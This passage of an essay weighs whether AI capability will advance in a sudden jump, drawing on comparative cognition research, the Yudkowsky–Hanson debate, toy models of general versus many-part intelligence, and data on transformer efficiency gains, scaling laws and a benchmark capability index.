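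The journal printed *Darwin's mistake* with replies, which MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008) describes as mostly vigorous opposition. Several of the replies cited dolphins and birds that seemed able to reason flexibly about relations. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap looks abrupt only because all our closest relatives are extinct. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, we might see every stage in between. The paper also argues that it is too early to reduce the gap to one trait.

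Other critics suspected that experience explained the gap between human and animal minds. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, found the evidence of a gap convincing but asked whether external symbols, such as words, had produced it. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might show more advanced relational thought if researchers gave them the early experiences that prepare children for it. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" find relational tasks easier, and children under four often need a word for the relation. But many of these tasks involve matching displays, so the animals may still be judging how varied the items in each display are, rather than how they relate to each other.

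I think Penn and his colleagues make a good case that people handle relations much better than any animal tested, but a weaker case that this required a new part. They say that species differ in how closely they approach the human ability, and that its components don't always occur together. If there is a new part, it would work on food, tools, relatives and numbers, so it would resemble a general core more than a specialised module such as a face detector.

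### What culture can explain

According to the third account, learning from others mattered most. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks involved the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone or working out what a person was trying to do.

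On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more computing power, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar amount on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues propose that humans evolved special social skills, which let children absorb what their group knows, and that most other human abilities develop from this.

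The averages hide some differences on individual tests. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tests of cause and effect, while chimpanzees did better at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. The social comparison also wasn't entirely fair, because the apes had to read the intentions of a human experimenter, while the children were dealing with their own species.

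Age is a bigger problem, because the study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. The researchers chose toddlers because schooling would have affected older children, but this means the study can't show whether a general advantage appears later. Cantlon and Piantadosi think it does, starting at about age three. They also argue that learning by watching someone else demands a lot of memory, because the learner can't control the pace. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by imitation, but only children learned the third.

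Culture can't be the whole explanation. The bonobo with the keyboard grew up with far more human teaching than any wild ape and still fell behind the child. Humans must inherit something that makes them better at using what others offer, whether it is a larger memory, a new ability or a stronger interest in other people.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that this inherited difference could be small. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then becomes very powerful. Chimpanzees have some culture, but humans had language to pass ideas on precisely, free hands to use them, and wider ranges to spread them across.

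Suppose, for illustration, that a group invents ten tricks in each generation and passes on a fixed share of those it already knows. If it passes on half, its stock settles at 20 tricks. At 90% it settles at 100, and at 99% it settles at 1,000. If nothing is lost, the stock keeps growing. Going from 90% to 99% might take only a slightly better memory or a few more words, but it eventually gives the group ten times as many tricks.

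Yudkowsky had also pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson replied that many people can't either, and nobody thinks they lack a special piece of brain architecture. He thought chimpanzees were clever enough for some simple jobs but, like most animals, wouldn't take orders. His point seems fair about simple jobs, but unwillingness doesn't explain why no chimpanzee, however willing, has learned to read a newspaper.

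### Why none of the accounts settles the pace

A single specialised part could have produced a sudden jump in human evolution, for example if one mutation allowed our ancestors to combine words. It is also possible that a general capacity grew gradually, if the number of neurons in the cortex rose for millions of years and abilities rose with it. People often associate general mechanisms with sudden jumps and specialised parts with gradual progress, which is the reverse of both cases.

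Each account also allows for both. Growing capacity could have crossed a threshold, as in the rule-learning model. Natural selection could have built relational reasoning in many small steps. Under Hanson's account, copying could have improved slowly until culture began to grow rapidly, even though the brain's architecture had hardly changed.

For this reason, Yudkowsky and Cannell can agree that the human brain is close to a large primate brain and still disagree about whether AI will advance suddenly. To choose between them, we would have to know how human abilities rose with brain size, which the neuron counts don't measure.

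### How researchers could separate the accounts

Researchers could test the capacity account by matching apes and young children on memory span and learning speed, then giving both groups relational problems that they can't solve by judging how varied things look. If the two groups did equally well, capacity would probably be enough to explain the difference between apes and humans. If the children still did much better, their advantage would have to come from a new part or from something they had learned from other people. Adults under heavy mental load rely less on abstract relations and more on what objects look like, which hints that the capacity account is right. But a new part might also need working memory, in which case mental load could have the same effect.

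Studying deaf people who grew up without access to a sign language could help show whether the human ability to reason about relations comes from a new part or from culture. If they could handle complicated relations in tasks without words, learning a language couldn't be the source of the ability. Wasserman's suggestion bears on the same question. If apes with the right early experiences learned to reason about roles and applied this to unfamiliar problems, a new part would not be needed to explain the human ability. A brain circuit that apes lack would be evidence for a new part, especially if damage to it stopped people from comparing relations on any subject but left their memory and learning speed intact.

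Archaeologists could compare the dates of new kinds of tools with changes in the brain and in population. Tools that became more complex as brains grew would support the capacity account, and tools that appeared and disappeared as groups gained and lost contact would support the cultural one. A sudden advance with no change in brain size or population would suggest a new part, although people might have had the part for thousands of years before they invented anything that survived.

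## Whether a general architecture implies a jump

Suppose psychologists and neuroscientists agreed tomorrow that the human mind has a general core. Someone who wanted to predict a sudden jump in AI from this would still need several other claims. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence comes mainly from a general core.
2. Building such a core takes only a few ideas.
3. AI developers are not yet using all of those ideas.
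4. An AI that lacks one of the ideas performs much worse than an AI that has them all.
5. A team that finds the last idea can turn it into a powerful AI faster than other teams can match it.
6. So one team's AI will suddenly become far more capable than anything before it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If there is no general core, a new idea might improve an AI's planning and leave everything else as it was. If a core takes hundreds of ideas to build, each one is a small part of the work. If developers already use all the ideas, they have nothing left to discover and will mostly improve AI by buying more computers. If an AI with most of the ideas works nearly as well as one with all of them, the last idea makes little difference. And if it takes ten years to turn the last idea into a powerful AI, everybody will see it coming and other teams will copy it. (A jump could still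 happen for other reasons, but this argument wouldn't be a reason to expect one.)

If a forecaster gives each of the five premises a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If neuroscientists then proved the premise that the mind has a general core, that chance would rise only to 24%.

Cognitive science supports at most the first premise. Test scores, brain scans and comparisons with apes are evidence about how people think. The small size of the genome doesn't show that a few ideas are enough, because the genome still has room for a very complicated design. The remaining premises are about what developers already know, how well unfinished AI systems work and how quickly companies copy one another.

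The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tries to separate whether a claim about the brain is true from how relevant it is to AI. Suppose the cortex had a 60% chance of being uniform if AI is easy to improve, and a 50% chance if AI is hard to improve. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then learned that the cortex is uniform, should think there is about a 55% chance that AI is easy to improve. The project also treats each piece of evidence as independent, which probably overstates the case for simplicity, because a small genome and a repetitive cortex are closely related facts.

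### Hardware or software as the last obstacle

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part of the project's model that deals with jumps. It concerns the arrival of machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant mental work that people do. The paper first considers whether hardware or software will be the last requirement to be met.

If the software is ready first, a jump happens only if an AI with slightly too little computing power is much less capable than one with enough. If the hardware is ready first, a jump happens only if the last idea supplies a missing part or few breakthroughs remain. For simplicity, this assumes that the remaining breakthroughs are all about the same size.

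To decide what counts as few, they look at the history of AI. They count three major paradigms so far: writing knowledge into programs by hand, searching through huge numbers of possibilities, and deep learning. They guess that there have been about ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. An "intermediate" number would be three to nine more paradigms and 10 to 100 more breakthroughs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks AI still needs four advances, including better understanding of language and common sense, and the ability to build on earlier learning. They point out that each of these might be a whole series of breakthroughs by their count, so his forecast could count as either "few" or "intermediate".

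Their "few" category also includes the possibility that no breakthroughs remain, which has different implications from one or two remaining. Byrnes has made a similar point about people who believe in a single key insight. If researchers have already found it, today's AI should be easy to improve, but if they haven't, today's AI may not lead to general intelligence however much they improve it.

Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis* describes the first possibility, that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to a wide range of experience at large scale. Byrnes believes the second. Both views involve a fairly simple general mechanism, but only Byrnes's gives a reason to expect a jump when somebody makes a discovery.

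If the key insight has already been found, the pace of progress depends largely on how ability rises with computing power. Cannell, who thinks the brain is a universal learning machine, claims that intelligence uses computing power in predictable ways and that progress is largely smooth. A reader of *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* objected that the gap between humans and chimpanzees makes this claim either false or irrelevant. Cannell attributes that gap to culture, which AI systems can already learn from.

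Spare hardware could make a jump bigger. If the last idea needed for the new AI came when the world already had far more computing power than the AI required, it could immediately run faster or in many copies. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI will take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. If so, existing data centres could run an enormous number of such AIs. But *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* does not treat spare hardware as enough to cause a jump, because developers might learn to use it gradually. They can also often make up for a missing idea with more computing power, so it may not be clear whether the idea or the computing power was the last obstacle.

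The authors summarise four well-known positions like this:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Economic growth | Accelerates with no significant doublings at an intermediate speed | Accelerates, with doublings that take about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years, or more slowly |
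| Many comparably powerful AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Readers cannot infer from this table who believes that intelligence has many parts. Hanson believes it does, and Christiano has said he disagrees with many of Hanson's claims about intelligence, but neither expects a jump.

### Three small models

Much of the disagreement is about how the parts of an AI combine. In the simplest model, the AI's ability is the sum of equal contributions from separate ideas. The last idea then adds 25% of the finished AI's ability if there are four ideas, but only 0.25% if there are 400.

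People who associate a general core with sudden progress and a collection of parts with gradual progress often seem to have a model like this in mind. Suppose it takes 40 years to find all the ideas needed, at a steady rate. If there are four ideas, one arrives every ten years and brings ten years' worth of progress at once. If there are 400, one arrives about every five weeks, and each brings too little progress to be called a jump.

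In the next model, a task needs ten parts, and a failure in any of them ruins the result. A program that repairs software might have to understand the complaint, find the right file, work out the cause, write a correction, test it, and so on. If each part works 70% of the time and failures are independent, the task succeeds about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If each part works 95% of the time, the task succeeds about 60% of the time.

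If every part improves by five percentage points a year, success on the whole task rises from 3% to 6%, 11%, 20%, 35% and then 60%. In five years the program goes from nearly useless to usually right without any important discovery. The last two years might surprise anyone who measured only the whole task and not the parts, which improved steadily.

Adding more parts makes this effect stronger. A task with 100 parts succeeds 0.6% of the time if each part is 95% reliable, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. So an AI that needs many parts may become useful more abruptly than one that needs a few.

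Suppose nine of the ten parts are 95% reliable but the tenth works only 10% of the time. The task then succeeds 6.3% of the time. Raising the tenth part's reliability to 95% would increase the success rate to 60%, whereas making one of the other nine perfect would increase it only to 6.6%. The weak part could be quite narrow, such as remembering what the program tried an hour ago. A system with no general core can therefore improve suddenly when one weak part is repaired.

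In real work, a failure usually does less damage, because people notice mistakes and try again. Suppose a program has ten parts that each succeed 70% of the time, and it can always tell when a part has failed and retry it once. Each part would then succeed 91% of the time, and the whole task would succeed 39% of the time instead of 3%. Checking one's work is a general ability, and it makes a big difference here because it improves all ten specialised parts.

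### Why many research efforts might smooth out progress

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that large jumps are unlikely. When thousands of people work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems. If AI needs solutions to all of these, solving one still leaves it limited by the rest. For example, if a task needs ten parts to work and each is 70% reliable, raising one to 95% raises success on the whole task only from about 3% to 4%.

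If the solutions can substitute for one another, their contributions add up, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. For example, if 100 research groups each contribute an average of one unit of progress a year, with a standard deviation of one, and their luck is independent, together they average 100 units a year with a standard deviation of only 10. According to the paper, researchers also try the easiest improvements first, which makes a single large insight harder to find later.

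Both arguments have exceptions. Fixing a weak part has limited value while others remain, but fixing the last one lets all the other parts work, as in the example with nine good parts. Luck cancels out only if the groups' results are mostly unrelated, and a better general method of learning would help all 100 groups in the same year. If their results correlated at just 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would be 33 instead of 10. In this respect, a general core would make progress less smooth.

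The DeepMind paper also cites historical evidence from AI Impacts' search for sudden advances in technology, which found several that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Because the search was extensive, the paper takes such events to be rare.

They accept that this record might not apply if a completely new approach replaced deep learning. They think that is unlikely, partly because companies have spent so much on hardware and training for the current approach, and partly because investors have less reason to fund alternatives while it keeps working. But this weakens their historical argument, which is that large jumps are rare where many people are looking hard for improvements. By their own account, relatively few people are looking hard for a replacement, so an easy discovery is more likely to go unnoticed there.

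Their claim is also about how ability rises with computing power, data and research effort. It doesn't imply that AI will improve at a steady pace from year to year, because AI that does research could make research effort grow very quickly.

### How much a partial version can do

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes a 1959 guess by I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, that no mechanical brain would be really useful "until it is somewhere near to the critical size". He expected only a very short time between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. His guess about usefulness was wrong for language models, which people found useful long before they could do most of a person's job.

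Byrnes thinks something similar may still be true of an AI that works like the brain. He expects people to ignore such an AI until it can do things that language models can't. He argues that anyone who expects gradual progress after that has to name an obstacle that is slow to remove and keeps the AI below superintelligence, but still lets it be impressive. He can't think of one, and he expects that about 100,000 existing papers on the brain would help researchers who got stuck.

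One reader of his essay replied that evolution can build something only in small steps that are each useful. If the brain's way of learning has 20 components, each must have helped when it first appeared, so researchers who rediscovered them might get a somewhat better AI with each one.

Another reader answered that researchers might not find the components in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder engines that also worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece could have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. This is a fair answer, and it means the usefulness of a partial version depends on which part is missing. Companies that need something to sell will look for partial versions that work, but they may not know enough about the finished design to build one.

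### Whether other teams can catch up

According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a team is more likely to keep its lead if it can keep its ideas secret, or if imitating a successful AI is about as hard as inventing one. High fixed costs also help by shutting out most competitors, as do large profits that the leader can spend on more hardware. A lead is harder to keep if teams can easily trade parts of their AI systems.

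The time it takes to copy an idea matters most when AI is improving quickly. If the best AI doubles some measure of ability every six months, a three-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as good as its rivals by that measure, and a two-year lead makes it 16 times as good.

Byrnes's forecast could support either answer on this point. He expects the new AI to need so little hardware that tens of thousands of groups could train one if they knew how, and he says the researchers looking for it tend to publish their papers and code. Both should help rivals. But he thinks the jump will probably be over before anyone releases a product based on the AI. Rivals would then have the necessary information but might not realise it was important.

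### Four combinations of structure and pace

Since the structure of intelligence doesn't settle the pace, all four combinations are possible, and each has a real supporter or example.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| General core | Byrnes: somebody will find a simple learning algorithm like the one in the cortex | Cannell: researchers already have most of the learning method, and ability grows with scale |
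| Many parts | Brain emulation, which does little until it is almost exactly right | Hanson: people and companies will collect thousands of useful tools |

Yudkowsky's early work is closer to brain emulation than to Byrnes's view. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as "a supersystem composed of many mutually interdependent subsystems" and rejected the idea that it has a single essence. He drew on Cosmides and Tooby, who defend massive modularity. He thought "physics envy", AI researchers' habit of looking for one simple principle that would explain everything, was central to the field's earlier failures.

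His subsystems support one another, unlike a list of separate skills. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the whole body rather than serving a single activity such as chasing prey. Losing it would kill a person, not just make them slightly less efficient. The paper's example of the eye fits the model in which every part has to succeed. If an eye needed five independent genes and each was present in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye.

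Yudkowsky thought human intelligence had arrived in much this way. Evolution produced increasingly complicated systems for other purposes, until our ancestors had all the parts that general intelligence needed. He expected AI to develop differently, because engineers can plan ahead and add several parts at once. They might begin with crude versions of all the subsystems, which together would make a "complete but imbecilic mind" that could then help to improve itself. So he explained how a mind with many parts could appear suddenly in evolution, but for AI he put more weight on self-improvement than on a last missing part.

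By 2011 he was arguing from the general factor and from the small differences between human and chimpanzee brains. This was a considerable change of emphasis from the paper, which had warned against looking for one key to intelligence. His idea that AI might need about ten more large insights falls somewhere between the two positions.

### A general model as one large step

A large step can also happen after all the important ideas are known, because of how AI developers spend their money. One critic of Drexler's comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised services together do what a general AI could, pointed out that training a separate model for every task is wasteful when developers can adapt one general model cheaply.

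Suppose automating each task separately, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, would cost $1 trillion. Companies would start with the most profitable task and might take decades to work through the rest. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but the next $1 trillion pays for 1,000 more. The critic called this one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

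Under the same cost structure, only a few companies could train the best general models. The critic thought that a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. Specialised AI systems would still exist, because a small model that only translates costs less to run than a general one.

The example assumes that a general model is worthless until the whole $999 billion has been spent. In practice, a cheaper general model can already do some tasks, and the critic accepted that generality comes in degrees. The critic estimated that a model that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as one that can automate a few valuable tasks.

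*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have halved the amount needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective compute roughly 11-fold a year. At that rate, developers would cover the smaller distance in just under five years and the larger one in about nine and a half, with a somewhat more general model each year.

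## How many insights the transformer era needed, and how smoothly it advanced

Language models let us check these arguments against a real case. Developers have used the same basic architecture since about 2018, it works in many domains, and there are good records of how quickly the models improved.

### One architecture for text, images and code

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, but the architecture can learn from anything that a developer can cut into a sequence of pieces, such as words or fragments of words in text, or small squares in a picture. Teams working on translation, speech and image recognition had mostly used different designs before. Now one model can learn all three, and nobody had to invent a separate method for French grammar or for sorting a list in Python. Someone with the few-insights view would expect this.

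The design has also changed surprisingly little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms don't look very different. Developers did add several things to the basic transformer:

- Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. Developers often follow it with training on people's ratings of the model's own answers.
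- A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each word, so a large model costs less to train and run.
- Reinforcement learning on reasoning gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out long attempts, and strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.
- Tool use lets a model run a search or a program and read the result.
- Longer context windows let a model take in a whole book at once.

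That makes five additions, which is still "few" by the standard of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which applies the word to as many as nine lesser breakthroughs. But the count depends on how finely we divide the changes. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2019 change made longer context windows practical but made the models somewhat worse, and later changes recovered most of the loss. These could count as one breakthrough or three, so measuring how much each change contributed is more useful.

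### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by how much computing power they save. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, the gain is tenfold. One estimate put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where this progress came from. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most replacements less than doubled the computing power required. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made a small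 model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues got a very different result when they varied the amount of computing power, because the transformer's advantage grew with it. The benefit of a 2022 correction grew too. Researchers had found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The table shows the estimates Gundlach and colleagues get when they extend these trends to the scale of 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column uses their logarithms.

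| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

On these figures, two ideas account for 88% of the gain, which strongly favours the few-insights view. But the largest transformer trained in the study had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the result. Researchers have also spent years learning to train big transformers well and almost no time doing the same for big LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage.

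If the figures are even roughly right, the biggest idea, the transformer, didn't deliver most of its benefit at once. Its advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and grew as companies bought more computers. A mixture-of-experts transformer appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage over the latter stays at twofold. Measured efficiency can therefore rise steadily when companies apply one old idea with a growing computing budget.

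The 77-fold gain was still fairly abrupt. At the average rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, 2.1-fold a year, it was worth nearly six years of progress. (The average includes the transformer itself, so progress before 2017 was probably slower and the jump somewhat larger.)

### Better data

Better training text also makes training more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven published recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Going from the oldest text to the newest made training 12 times as efficient, and going from the oldest recipe to the newest made it 3.7 times as efficient. Here too the gains overlapped. Making both changes raised efficiency 15-fold over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold.

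The oldest recipe in this experiment was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest architectural change, the switch to transformers. Patel and Han also suspect that clean text matters more to small models, which have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. They think later model improvements mattered mainly because they made much bigger training runs possible.

Some of the gain from data is narrower than it looks. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, whose training included vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

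OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2, and a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that this reduction is the product of four gains: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the hardware, and eightfold from better data. He stresses that he is not an expert on training language models and did not check the figures in detail.

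Better data fits Hanson's picture more closely than Yudkowsky's, because it is content produced by a great many people filtering web pages, writing model answers and designing exercises. So the few-insights view describes the architecture fairly well, but much of what developers have done with it fits the accumulation view.

Companies also keep some methods secret, which could give one of them a lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to measure how much these secrets help. At the frontier, they helped less than scale. Between LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-4.5, larger scale accounted for more than the entire gain on a broad multiple-choice exam, and other factors partly offset its effect. For small models that reach a given score with less computing power, company secrets and shared methods mattered about equally.

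### AlphaGo Zero and the argument from citations

Before language models became important, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over a much narrower system, AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind announced it in October 2017. It learned Go without studying any human games and surpassed the best players after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky called this evidence for his side. The program was simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two, and it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. A single laboratory had built it without relying on a market of specialised components. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any of them, and no AI had improved itself in that time. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is unusual in letting a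 program practise against itself.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any system as broad as a human mind. The best evidence would come from the broadest systems available.

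One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The similarity between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 is evidence of this kind, and both are much broader systems than a Go program. It counts against Hanson if "complex" refers only to the architecture, but it is weaker evidence if the term also covers data preparation, the several stages of training and the tools, all of which have become more elaborate.

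In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson also argued that one large advance should change our estimate of how lumpy AI research is no more than one large earthquake should change our estimate of how earthquake sizes vary, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed testing for lumpiness with citations, since bigger advances attract more of them. If we divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields follow nearly the same curve. A paper with 100 citations in a field that averages 20 then counts the same as one with 25 in a field that averages five, because both have five times the average. If AI research were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should be much further above the average than the top papers in other fields, but Hanson did not expect to find this.

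The citation curve is a doubtful test of lumpiness because it is so similar across fields. Physics produced nuclear weapons, Hanson's own example of a big lump, so if its citations look like those of other fields, citations may not capture the kind of lump that matters here. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't show. In the post he admitted that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, though he thought this unlikely. One reader objected that companies keep some of their most important research secret, so nobody can cite it.

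Direct measurements of performance are more convincing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulations and other problems. She found that algorithms mostly improved in small steps, and fairly smoothly over the years. This supports Hanson on older software, although those problems were all narrow.

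### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a blogger scored the predictions in the collected debate that events had tested. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, would fail, and AI was clearly arriving before brain emulation. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike and that improvements would spread between teams. He had also given more weight to computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

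The blogger left two of the most relevant questions open. AlphaGo Zero needed no human knowledge, but language models need an enormous amount. On the number of insights, the blogger leaned towards Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued in the debate, but the blogger found no clear prediction of this in the text. Overall, the blogger judged that Hanson had done a little better.

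Readers disagreed with several of the scores:

- Some pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and that two language models can't easily pool what they have learned. Others cited experiments in which averaging two networks' parameters did combine their skills, but this generally requires networks that began training from the same point.
- One thought GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with far more computing power and a few concrete improvements, which would favour Yudkowsky on the number of insights.
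- Another imagined sending modern research papers back to 2008 without modern chips. Researchers would have made fast progress, the reader thought, because they would have known what to build.
- One suggested postponing judgement on most of the questions, and another thought that language models were overhyped and not the route to general AI.

At the smallest scale that Epoch AI quotes, the transformer was only about six times as efficient as an LSTM, so someone who received only the papers in 2008 would have had a useful design but little of its eventual advantage. Someone who received only the chips would have wasted much of their power on LSTMs. For the transformer, the contributions of algorithms and computing power mostly can't be separated, so it makes little sense to ask which mattered more.

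### Scaling laws

The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained followed a regular scaling law:

loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−0.093)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the computing power used in training, and k is a constant. The 1.9 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Ten times as much computing power cuts the part above the floor by 19%, since 10^(−0.093) is about 0.81. A model with a loss of 4.4 would improve to about 3.9. Halving the part above the floor would take roughly 1,700 times as much computing power.

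With computing power growing about fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If the design stayed the same, the loss would fall by a predictable amount in that time, with no threshold. But people buy models for what they can do, so we also need to measure that.

### The record of the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which is possible because scores on them tend to rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

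Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 and the best model gains 0.55 units of capability a year, the rate they found. The best score could then rise from 10% to 50% in one year and to 90% the next. Judged by this benchmark alone, AI would seem to have gone from failure to mastery in two years, even though capability rose at a constant rate.

For the public index, Epoch AI rescales these units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives four of the record scores Epoch has published. Epoch adjusts them slightly as new results come in.

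| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The record's growth sped up once, around April 2024, and has been fairly steady since. Epoch found that the record rose about 15 points a year after that date, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. Epoch's more recent figure is 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year.

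The faster rate began shortly before companies released the first models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Among the models that Ho and colleagues list, the record rose from 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 2.16 for o1-mini in September. This three-month rise equals about eight points on the public scale, or a year of progress at the earlier rate. Reasoning may be the most important new idea since the transformer, yet the step was far smaller than the jumps of ten years' progress that AI Impacts found to be rare.

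No company kept a long lead early in this period. In the same list, the record passed from OpenAI to Anthropic with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, back to OpenAI with GPT-4o in May, to Anthropic again in June and back to OpenAI in September. OpenAI then held it until the list ends with GPT-5. The list leaves out many models, so there may have been more changes. Ho and colleagues also found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress.

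Steady gains on this index can have large and rapid effects. Ho and colleagues compared the index with how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. By their formula, each gain of 0.55 units multiplies the length of those tasks by about 7.6, so a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

For a few years, many researchers thought language models gained some abilities in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. GPT-3's smaller versions, for instance, got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

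In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed sudden jumps in ability to how answers were scored. An arithmetic answer counted only if every digit was right, so the score behaved like success on a task where every part must go right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 95%, its score on whole five-digit answers rises from 3% to 77%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores disappeared.

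This explained much of the effect but probably not all of it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. All-or-nothing scoring also matters to someone who needs a correct sum, because four correct digits out of five are no use. Individual abilities can therefore arrive suddenly in a way that matters to users, while an index of many abilities rises smoothly.

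### Room for a later insight

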